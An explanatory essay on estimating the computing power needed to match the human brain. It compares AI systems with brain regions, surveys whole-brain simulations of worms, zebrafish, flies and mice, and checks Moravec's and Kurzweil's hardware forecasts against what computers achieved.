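The factor of 10 allows for the eye's finer resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres and the network takes in about 150,000 values. The factor of 100 is the extra computing used by BiT-L, a larger network that performed better on photographs unlike those it was trained on. Carlsmith says the factor of 1,000 is arbitrary. A different starting task would also change the result. In 2020, a leading network for locating every object in a picture used 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much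 as the classifier.

These results are similar to the 1e13 to 1e17 that Carlsmith got by counting signals, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement confirms little. The table is more useful for showing that an F well above 1e17 requires assuming the classifier uses less than a thousandth of the computing needed to do the job of 1 percent of V1. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence that his range is not far too low.

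### Speech, translation and sound

Eric Drexler applied the same reasoning to several abilities in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He compared the fraction of a 1e15 FLOP/s machine's computing power that each system used with the fraction of the brain's activity that a person might devote to the same task. His work also helped inspire the comparison with the visual cortex.

Deep Speech 2, a system that transcribed speech about as accurately as people, used about 1e9 FLOP/s, a millionth of the reference machine. Drexler assumed that the same task occupies more than a thousandth of the brain, which makes F less than 1e12. Google's translation system used about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation occupies 1 percent of the brain, F is 1e13. In 2005, Kurzweil made a similar estimate from Lloyd Watts's software for locating sounds, which needed 1e11 calculations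 per second. He assigned the task 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 1e14.

Drexler's conclusion that 1e15 FLOP/s probably exceeds the brain's capacity therefore has a wide margin. His speech figure would have to be 1,000 times too low, and his translation figure 100 times too low, to reach 1e15. But the margin depends on the share of the brain he assumes each task uses. If the part of translation that Google's system automated occupied 0.01 percent of the brain instead of 1 percent, F would be 1e15.

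### How closely networks resemble the visual cortex

The comparison with visual cortex would be more convincing if networks and brains processed images in similar ways. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues predicted recordings from monkeys using the internal activity of a network trained to recognise objects. That activity accounted for about half of the explainable variance in two later visual areas. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues reported a similar result for V1, where a network trained to classify images explained 51.6 percent, slightly more than the 49.8 percent explained by a network trained directly on the recordings.

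Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks networks by how well they match primate neural recordings and behaviour. Early work found that better classifiers generally predicted neural activity better, but the link weakened among the best classifiers. Networks can therefore improve at classification without becoming more like the brain.

The largest recent model does not use the task. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained the central part of their network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, then froze it and fitted only the remaining parts to each new animal. On data from three mice in an earlier study, their design was 25 to 46 percent more accurate than the previous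 best model. The model also predicted responses to patterns it was not trained on, such as moving dots.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as a correlation, adjusted so that 1 is the best score the noise in the recordings allows. For one mouse studied across 14 sessions, their model's score for the typical neuron ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 depending on the session, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained on a single session. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variance explained, so the first range corresponds to about 34 to 58 percent. The monkey results, at about half, fall within that range, though the species and stimuli differ too much for a direct comparison. The mouse recordings captured only six or seven frames per second, so the score does not test whether the model gets the timing of single spikes right.

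A model can score well for a trivial reason. Konrad Kording warned Carlsmith that one simple fact about a computer can explain half the variance in the activity of its transistors. The mouse model also passed a test that can't be passed with a single fact of that kind. Using the numbers the model had learned for each neuron, and no anatomical data, Wang and colleagues could identify which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

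For the functional method, the change in how researchers build these models matters more than the scores. The earlier results suggested that learning a useful task makes a network resemble the cortex, so there was some reason to think an image classifier does part of the cortex's job. In mice, the best models now learn directly from recordings. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* cites a finding that prior training on other vision tasks helped little, and that the resulting networks may miss the order in which visual areas build on one another. A model trained on recordings may describe the cortex better, but it doesn't show how much computing is enough for any of the cortex's tasks.

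### Does the machine do the region's whole job?

The visual cortex clearly can't serve as a yardstick, because machines imitate only part of what it does. In mice, activity in V1 also reflects the animal's movements and its estimate of where it is in a maze. Human V1 can fill in missing parts of a moving pattern, which simple classifiers don't do. When Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in monkey V1, the image accounted for more than 15 percent of the variance in only about half of them. The researchers discarded the rest, so high scores for the remaining neurons don't show what the discarded ones were doing.

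The mouse model takes running speed and pupil size as inputs, and removing them lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 percent. But the test averages each neuron's responses over repeated showings of the same video, which removes much of the activity that varies with behaviour. The test is therefore a poor measure of how much of the cortex's work concerns something other than the image. Wang and colleagues also note that they modelled only parts of the mouse visual system, and only during passive viewing.

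Defenders of the method can answer that they never credit the machine with the work of the whole region. Carlsmith's high estimate credits the classifier with a thousandth of what 1 percent of V1 does, and Drexler counted only the brain activity that might serve the task. This answer works if the machine does some definite fraction of the region's work, however small. Carlsmith doubts that it must, and asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. If the machine and the region do different kinds of work, choosing a very small fraction doesn't make the estimate cautious.

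The defence is better for the retina, where the output is known and a model can be checked against it. Moravec's list of operations was too short, but *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes work on a network model that explained how several surprisingly complex responses, including the response to a missing flash, arise from simpler computations in the same circuit. If so, adding the missing operations to the list does not increase the computing needed in proportion.

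### Is the region typical of the brain?

The retina is thin, transparent and specialised for one set of tasks. It has fewer connections than the cortex, its signals mostly travel in one direction, and it probably changes less with experience. Any of these differences could make an average piece of brain harder to imitate than a piece of retina of the same size.

Moravec argued the reverse, that scaling up from the retina may give too high a figure. Vision is so important to survival that evolution could have packed more computing into the retina than into most nervous tissue. Drexler also assumed that the brain is less active per unit of volume than a working retina. Meister did not consider the retina particularly simple, since it probably has about a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

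Carlsmith worries most about the difference in learning. By his figures, however, learning takes about as much computing as synaptic transmission, so leaving it out would make the estimate too low by a factor of about two. The error would be much larger only if the brain's learning rules are far more complicated than the models he considered.

The visual cortex is more like the rest of the cortex, but the cortex is not typical of the brain by every measure. The cortex has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons but about four-fifths of its mass. Carlsmith measured the visual cortex's share by neuron count, and using mass instead would probably make the share larger and F smaller.

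### Is the machine close to the cheapest way of doing the job?

The networks trained on retinal recordings are probably inefficient. The salamander network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s to process an image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, at ten images a second, needs half as much to process an input 60 times as large, and it detects edges as a step toward identifying the object. Carlsmith suspects that the retinal networks use far more computing than the retina's job requires, partly because nobody had tried hard to make them small. The network that imitated a single cortical neuron was also larger than necessary. Researchers later matched its accuracy with about 2,000 times fewer parameters.

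Models of the cortex are getting smaller too. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* uses networks with only two layers to predict responses in V1 of mice and monkeys. The mouse recordings covered 29,608 neurons, but the analysis kept only the 14,504 that responded reliably. Spike-by-spike prediction is harder than edge detection, and Moravec's programs needed little computation because they did less. A defender of high estimates could point to this difference, but the brain's tasks may not depend on every spike that the retina sends.

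An incomplete machine is a bigger problem for this method than an inefficient one. A machine that does a region's whole job inefficiently gives an F that is higher than necessary but still enough. But F comes out too low if a machine does only part of the job and is treated as doing all of it, and a forecaster who relies on that figure will expect capable machines too early. The low estimates from speech, translation and edge detection are the most vulnerable to this error.

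## Have brain simulations shown how much detail is needed?

The main weakness of comparing machines with brain regions is that someone has to guess what share of the brain's work the machine is doing. A model of a whole brain, connected to a body, would avoid that guess. If the model behaved like the animal, its level of detail would be enough. Researchers have modelled all or much of the nervous system of worms and flies, and have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. So far, no model matches its animal closely enough to show which details could be left out.

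"Brain simulation" usually means any computer model of brain activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" more narrowly. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs from the same inputs and starting conditions, but not necessarily its internal causes. An emulation must also reproduce those causes, at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

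The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets minimum conditions for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons and different types of cell, follow an accurate map of the synapses (a connectome), use at least point neurons, and run on the timescale of spikes. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) also requires multi-compartment neurons, learning, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. Both lists are working definitions, and a model that meets either one may still be inaccurate. Nobody has shown that a model must meet the stricter list to behave like the animal.

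### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, should be the easiest animal to match in a simulation. Researchers have had a map of its wiring, pieced together from several worms, since 1986, but no model reproduces its full range of behaviour.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built software that can represent the worm's neurons at several levels of detail, from integrate-and-fire units to multi-compartment cells with ion channels. Its virtual worm can crawl. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. Few of the worm's ion channels have been measured electrically, so the project had to borrow values from other species.

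BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a worm's simulated brain, body and surroundings in a feedback loop. It models 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and connects the neurons to a body with 96 muscles. The researchers checked their cell models against electrical recordings from five neurons. Rather than measuring the synapses, they adjusted them until the correlations between different neurons' activity were similar to those in living worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real ones do, but the model covers only this one kind of behaviour and fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

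The wiring map alone cannot supply those settings. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the map predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which none of the worm models include. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model that matches one worm's wiring exactly may be wrong for another.

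Simeon and colleagues (2024) left out the biology and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the error kept falling at the same rate with more data, predicting 180 time-steps instead of about 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations in the narrow sense, and we can learn little from their success about which parts of a neuron matter.

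### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons. Its brain is transparent, so researchers can watch most of it at once by calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active. No finished wiring map exists yet, so most models of the fish start from recordings of neural activity.

The main test of such models is ZAPBench, a dataset and forecasting contest from Lueckmann and colleagues (2025). They recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, at roughly one image per second. Its head was fixed, but it could try to swim in response to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. A model receives 10 seconds of activity and must predict the next 30. Its score is the average absolute error for each neuron. The contest keeps one of the nine kinds of scene out of the training data to test whether a model generalizes.

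Immer and colleagues (2025) entered a network that predicts the next frames of the three-dimensional video directly, without first picking out single neurons. It beat models of individual neurons' activity when both were given only a short stretch of past activity, and did about as well when they were given more. Training it first on two other fish did not help. Long forecasts remain difficult for every method so far. A wiring map of the same fish should follow, which would let researchers test how much adding the connections to a model improves its predictions.

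ZAPBench tests how well a model predicts neural activity, and a good score would not make the model an emulation. The images are also taken about a hundred times too slowly to follow the fastest neurons, so a model could score well while getting the timing of every spike wrong.

Two smaller models suggest that some tasks can be reproduced without much biological detail. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of a fish's brainstem that holds the eyes in position. They turned the map into a network in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, with no spikes or ion channels. The network correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues (2024) simplified further in simZFish, where one unit represents a population of similar neurons. Their network controlled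 a robot that held its place in flowing water by sight alone, as larval zebrafish do.

These results give some support to low estimates of F, but a model can easily pass a narrow test of behaviour with very little detail. Both results concern reflexes, and neither model has to learn, choose between goals or do anything else a larva does.

### The fruit fly and the claim of an upload

The fruit fly has the largest brain for which scientists have a complete wiring map. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a network of more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with about 50 million connections. They set each neuron's synapses to excite or inhibit based on the neurotransmitter it was predicted to release. When they activated the model's taste neurons or the touch neurons of its antennae, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding and grooming in real flies. The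 wiring map, the neurotransmitter predictions and very simple model neurons were enough to recover these pathways.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom and then ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest.

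The company combined Shiu's brain model, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a published virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program exchanges information between brain and body. Contact with virtual sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate flies' movements, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It calls the activity of the visual system "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

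Walking therefore comes from the controllers, and the brain model mostly selects what the body does and in which direction. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, objects that such a body can hide errors in the brain model. The controllers might smooth even random signals into something that looks like a fly's behaviour. The foundation illustrates this with a diagram but doesn't report a test. A simple test would be to shuffle the fly's wiring and see whether the virtual fly still found its food.

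Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also asks how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon Systems, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon itself writes that its results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce the fly's full range of behaviour. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and worked on the demonstration, holds shares in the company and co-wrote the 2025 report, so the report's assessment of his work is not fully independent.

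The earlier result on feeding and grooming pathways is better evidence because it does not depend on the video, but it covers only a few pathways. The model also has no learning, hunger or hormones, whereas a living fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten.

### Mouse cortex and models the size of a human brain

Researchers simulating a mammal's brain have no complete wiring map to work from. The largest piece of mouse brain that has been reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled about 52,000 neurons in the same region. They inferred the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the neurons fired much as they do in living mice. The Blue Brain Project published a model of 4.2 million neurons, less than a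 tenth of a rat's brain. Schons notes that no rodent model yet controls a virtual body, so nobody has tested whether one can reproduce an animal's behaviour.

Other teams have aimed for size. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, list two recent examples before describing their own.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuriyama and colleagues (2025), whole mouse cortex | 9 million, with biophysical detail | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer |
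| Lu and colleagues (2024), human brain scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs) |
| CerebroSim (2026), human brain scale | 86 billion, integrate-and-fire | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer |

CerebroSim sustained 2.4e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for matching the brain. This does not confirm his range, because the figure is the speed at which one machine ran one program, and a slower machine could run the same model by taking longer. The model also does not perform any of the tasks a person does.

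To build the model, Feng and colleagues divided the brain into small blocks and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter on a brain scan. They used a second kind of scan, which traces the brain's large fibre bundles, to set the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. Inside the blocks, they used a standard circuit of cortical layers. The program then drew the individual connections, their strengths and their delays at random. The connections never change, so the model can't learn. Its neurons receive random background spikes instead of sights or sounds, and its output isn't translated into speech or movement.

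A person's skills and memories presumably depend on which synapses are strong and which are weak, and the model contains none of that information. Similarly, a processor with the right number of transistors, connected at random with roughly the right density, would not run software. CerebroSim is meant for studying the brain at rest, in health and in epilepsy. Feng and colleagues show that the firing of 5,638 neurons in one sensory area looks steadier in the healthy version than in the epileptic one. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such models and real brain scans.

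These models don't think, but that isn't evidence that integrate-and-fire neurons are too simple, because a network of perfectly realistic neurons would also fail to think if its connections were random.

Fitting the settings to data would fix this, but for large models it takes a lot of computing, because the model has to run many times while a program adjusts the settings. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes detailed spiking models as poorly suited to such repeated runs.

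### The hardware needed to run a brain model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed to run models of several animals' brains in real time at two levels of detail. The simple case uses integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex case uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that briefly grow stronger or weaker with use. Both are near the lower end of the levels of detail Sandberg and Bostrom listed. Neither includes lasting changes at synapses, so a brain emulated this way could not form new memories. Both also omit glia, neuromodulators and the computing needed to fit the model.

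For each case they counted the operations in the equations and multiplied by the numbers of neurons and synapses. They did this both for a program that updates everything at each time-step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, and for an event-driven program, which skips inactive synapses. The event-driven program needs several orders of magnitude less computing, even if it still updates the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons at every step. The saving is smaller in dense networks with many spikes, because keeping track of the events then takes a lot of computing too. Few of the programs that neuroscientists run on GPUs support the event-driven method yet.

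The table compares the published totals with a rougher calculation based on Schons's rule that a modelled neuron and its synapses need 1 to 10 million operations per second.

| Animal | Neurons | Operations/s by Schons's rule | Published FLOP/s | Published memory | Hardware that should suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 3e8 to 3e9 | | | one GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1e11 to 1e12 | | | one GPU |
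| Mouse | 70 million | 7e13 to 7e14 | 1e14, or 5e15 to 1e16 | 1 to 2 terabytes | a small GPU cluster |
| Human | 86 billion | 9e16 to 9e17 | 1e19 | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes | one of the largest AI clusters |

The two published figures for the mouse differ by a factor of 50 to 100. The lower one appears in the full report and the higher one, like the human figure, in the online summary. They may refer to different ways of updating synapses. If a program updated each of 1e14 synapses at every time-step of 0.1 milliseconds, it would make 1e18 updates per second. The human figure of 1e19 FLOP/s would allow ten operations per update, which is what one would expect if the program worked this way.

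The memory figures are less sensitive to this choice, because a program has to store a synapse whether or not it is active. Memory is also often a tighter limit on a simulation than FLOP/s. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent GPU, can perform the lower mouse estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the mouse model takes four to seven of these GPUs. A human-sized model would need roughly 3,500 to 10,400 for memory alone.

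This imbalance has grown for decades. Every two years for the past 20 years, the peak speed of processors has grown by a factor of about 3, the rate at which they can fetch data from memory by 1.6, and the capacity of the links between chips by 1.4. Memory size has lagged too. The El Capitan supercomputer is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

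Links between processors are a problem because one spike may have to reach thousands of neurons spread across the machine. In CerebroSim, the average message carries 357 bytes, but the network works efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending each message separately would use only about 4 percent of the network's capacity, so Feng and colleagues made the program combine messages that travel the same way. It also uses the natural delay between a spike and its arrival to send some messages early. Even so, they achieved 2.4e16 FLOP/s, only about 1 percent of the rated speed of the nodes they used. Lu's human-scale model ran 120 times slower than real time, which Schons attributes to the connections between GPUs.

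To save memory, CerebroSim stores the starting number of a random-number generator instead of the synapses themselves, and recreates each synapse when it is needed to deliver a spike. Izhikevich's program used a similar method in the 2000s. In a test on part of CerebroSim's model, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent. But the method works only because the connections are random and never change. A program can't recreate a real brain's wiring from a random number, and it has to store every synapse that changes with learning. An emulation of a particular person's brain would therefore need much more memory than a random network of the same size.

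### Removing detail until the model fails

The question of how much detail is needed could be settled for a small animal by an experiment with four steps:

1. Record an animal's neural activity and behaviour, then map the wiring and chemistry of the same animal's brain.
2. Build a model with more detail than seems necessary and fit it to part of the data.
3. Test it on new situations, including interventions such as silencing a neuron, and compare the results with the living animal.
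4. Remove one kind of detail, fit the model again and repeat the tests, until it fails.

The simplest model that still passes has enough detail for that animal and those tests. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting this kind of detailed work in worms, larval fish and flies. They think the worm may be the only animal that can currently be modelled at very high resolution.

Fitting the model again in step 4 is essential. When Zhao and colleagues removed the branches of the neurons from BAAIWorm, or the connections between them, the network's activity changed and the worm crawled forward less well. This small version of the experiment shows that the fitted model relies on these parts, but not that a worm model needs branched neurons, because a model with point neurons and different settings might crawl just as well. The order of removal can also matter. A model might still work after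 losing either gap junctions or neuropeptides, but not both, if one can make up for the other.

Interventions help when several models fit the same recordings. If two neurons always fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. Silencing one of the two distinguishes these possibilities.

The choice of test also depends on what one wants to know. Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's, whatever happens inside it. The Carboncopies Foundation also requires the internal activity to match. For estimating F, a behavioural test is the relevant one, provided it covers a wide range of situations.

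Nobody can yet carry out even the first step in full. The shares of neurons recorded in this table are Schons's estimates.

| Animal | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | about 50% | complete, in several animals |
| Larval zebrafish | about 80% | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
| Fruit fly | about 1% | complete |
| Mouse | about 2% | about 0.2% of the brain |
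| Human | close to 0% | about 0.00007% of the brain |

The high figures for worms and fish come from slow calcium imaging. Voltage imaging has captured spikes from a quarter to a third of a larval fish's brain at more than 200 images per second, but in only one fish. Existing wiring maps also lack most of the chemical information that determines how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal, which is why the forthcoming wiring map of the ZAPBench fish matters.

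### How close a match has to be

No model will reproduce an animal's neural activity exactly, and that activity itself varies from trial to trial. A neuron that fires ten spikes in response to a flash may fire eight or twelve the next time. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting a model's error if it is no larger than the animal's own variation across repeated trials.

This standard also allows for small errors that grow. In a network that amplifies tiny differences, even a perfect model would eventually diverge from the recording, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. A fair comparison must therefore use short forecasts, or features that stay stable from trial to trial, such as how often the animal turns and how it reacts to a threat.

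But the measured variation includes instrument error as well as the brain's own noise, so poor recordings make the standard easier to meet. With one image per second, a model that leaves out fast electrical events may look as good as one that includes them, and researchers would wrongly conclude that those events don't matter. These experiments can show that a detail is unnecessary only if their instruments could have detected the effect of removing it.

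The second choice is whether to model one individual or a typical member of its species. Worms with quite different synapses all crawl and find food, so a model of a typical worm can differ from any given worm by as much as worms differ from one another. A model that reproduced one animal's memories would have to match that animal far more closely.

### Jonas and Kording's microprocessor

Jonas and Kording found that even perfect recordings may not reveal which details matter. In their 2017 paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they studied a simulated 6502 chip as if it were a brain while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

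One of their methods was to disable transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called the ones needed only for *Donkey Kong* the "*Donkey Kong* transistors", but they carry out simple operations that are not specific to that game.

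The study gives a reason to be cautious about step 4. Suppose a model of a fly stops grooming when its gap junctions are removed. The gap junctions might compute something about grooming, or they might only supply something general, such as a steady level of activity, that a simpler device could also supply. The experiment would therefore find a level of detail that is enough, but not necessarily the minimum.

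The simulated chip also offers some hope, because it played the games correctly without anyone needing to understand them at the level of transistors. Its builders had copied the wiring and already knew what a transistor does. A brain emulation could likewise succeed without a theory of thought if researchers had an accurate map and knew how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves. For a fly, they have the map but not this knowledge of its neurons and synapses.

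Because no real brain's design is fully known, the Carboncopies Foundation proposes testing methods on virtual brain tissue first. Researchers would generate artificial recordings and scans from a circuit they already know, then check whether their methods recover its design. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a living brain, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will, because the virtual tissue contains no unknown biology.

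### Whether the answer would apply to people

Results from a worm or a fly might overstate or understate the detail needed to simulate a human brain. Most of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on neuropeptides, so a worm model may need chemical detail that a human model could leave out. But human cortical neurons have large, complicated dendrites, so a point neuron that is good enough for a fly may be too simple for them.

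Recordings of small animals also last only minutes or hours, and the models mostly leave out learning. Slow changes in synapses or gene activity could have no visible effect in a test that short but be essential to someone learning a language over several years. A fly model that feeds and grooms correctly has not been tested on planning or conversation, and nobody knows whether those abilities need different kinds of detail or only more neurons of the same kind.

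Zanichelli and colleagues hope to use small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour. Researchers could then apply those rules to a wiring map of a mammal's brain without recording all of its neurons. Schons expects that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if at all, so researchers would have to check the rules for mammals against small samples of the brain and against behaviour.

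## Did human-level AI arrive when computers reached the predicted power?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and computers have now passed most of those estimates. The fastest supercomputer performed more than 1e13 operations per second by 2002, 1e14 by 2005 and 1e16 by 2011. No machine with anything like a person's range of abilities appeared in those years. That counts against the crudest form of the computing-equivalence argument, in which capable machines follow as soon as any computer reaches F, the computing power needed to match the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil were more careful. They specified the hardware's price as well as its speed, and they often predicted that the hardware would arrive before the intelligence.

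### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

Moravec's forecasts grew out of a disagreement with his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy. In the early 1970s McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was trying to make a computer see in stereo, and his laboratory's machine was far too slow to do even that in real time. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 1e12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers had.

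In 1974 he suggested closing the gap by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. He thought this would take about ten years and a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from later in the decade, he hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody paid for such a machine, and he eventually based his predicted dates on how cheap ordinary computers would become.

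Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* raised the brain figure to 1e13, using the retina as a yardstick. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The book's section "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028 for human-level AI, though some critics have read 2010 as his date. The book also describes robots with roughly human perception and movement working beside people in half a century. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised the figure to 1e14 and predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030. He thought machines would take about another 50 years to match people at what people do best, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination.

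Kurzweil started from a higher figure and expected faster progress. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2e16 calculations per second. In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 20 years. By 2005 he had halved his estimate for the brain, and Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him predicting that $1,000 would buy 1e16 calculations per second by around 2020. A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives 2025 as the year computers would be able to simulate an entire human brain, and 2030 as the year $1,000 would buy a thousand times the brain's power.

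Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has hardly changed. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the prediction in his 2005 book that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept to 2029.

| Forecast | Brain figure, operations/s | Machine | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level AI |
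|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988 | 1e13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | |
| | | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 | about 2028 to 2038 |
| Moravec 1997–98 | 1e14 | $1,000 computer | before 2030 | by about 2050 |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 2e16 | $1,000 computer | about 2020 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil 2005 | 1e16 | $1,000 computer | about 2020 | by the end of the 2020s |

Each man also had a reason to expect software to follow. Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on slow computers. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second, because budgets shrank and more groups had to share them. After 1990 the power available to researchers doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

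He also listed what robot vision could do at each speed. A million instructions per second were enough to track a white line, a hundred million to follow a road, and ten billion to pick out objects in clutter. The list is suggestive, but he drew it up after the fact and could choose which achievements to include.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from neuroscience. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, so researchers would soon understand the brain well enough to copy its methods.

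### When the hardware arrived

The table shows when machines first reached the speeds in these forecasts. The supercomputer speeds come from the 64-bit arithmetic benchmark used for the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking. The chip speeds are manufacturers' ratings at lower precision, and the prices are approximate.

| Speed | Fastest supercomputer | Single chip or graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | GTX 1080 Ti, 2017, $700 (32-bit) |
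| 1e14 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | V100, 2017, $10,000 (16-bit); RTX 3080, 2020, $700 (16-bit) |
| 1e15 | Roadrunner, 2008 | H100, 2022, $30,000 (16-bit) |
| 1e16 | K computer, 2011 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025, tens of thousands of dollars (4-bit) |
| 1e18 | Frontier, 2022 | none |

Computers reached the power Moravec forecast in 1988 earlier than he expected. He had predicted that a $10 million machine would perform 1e13 operations per second by 2010. Moravec later recalled that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than that speed. Consumer graphics cards reached the same speed 13 years before his date for the personal computer.

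His later forecast was also accurate, if we accept a graphics card's 16-bit arithmetic operations as equivalent to the general instructions he was counting. In 2020, a $700 card could perform 1e14 such operations per second. But his memory forecast was far off. He thought a humanlike computer would need 1e14 bytes, and that card held 1e10.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. He had the speed of supercomputers about right, but he expected that speed to become cheap much sooner than it did. In 2020, $1,000 bought around 1e14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, about a hundredth of what he had predicted. In 2025, Nvidia's best consumer card cost $2,000 and performed about 1.7e15 operations per second at only 4-bit precision, still less than a tenth of his figure per $1,000.

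Numerical precision can change these comparisons by more than a factor of ten. In late 2024 the El Capitan supercomputer reached about 1.7e18 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision. The same year, the company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each rated at about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision but only 6.7e13 at 64-bit. The cluster's 16-bit rating is therefore about 1e20 FLOP/s, or 60 times El Capitan's speed, while its 64-bit rating is only about four times El Capitan's speed. Both ratios compare a manufacturer's maximum with a speed measured on a real calculation.

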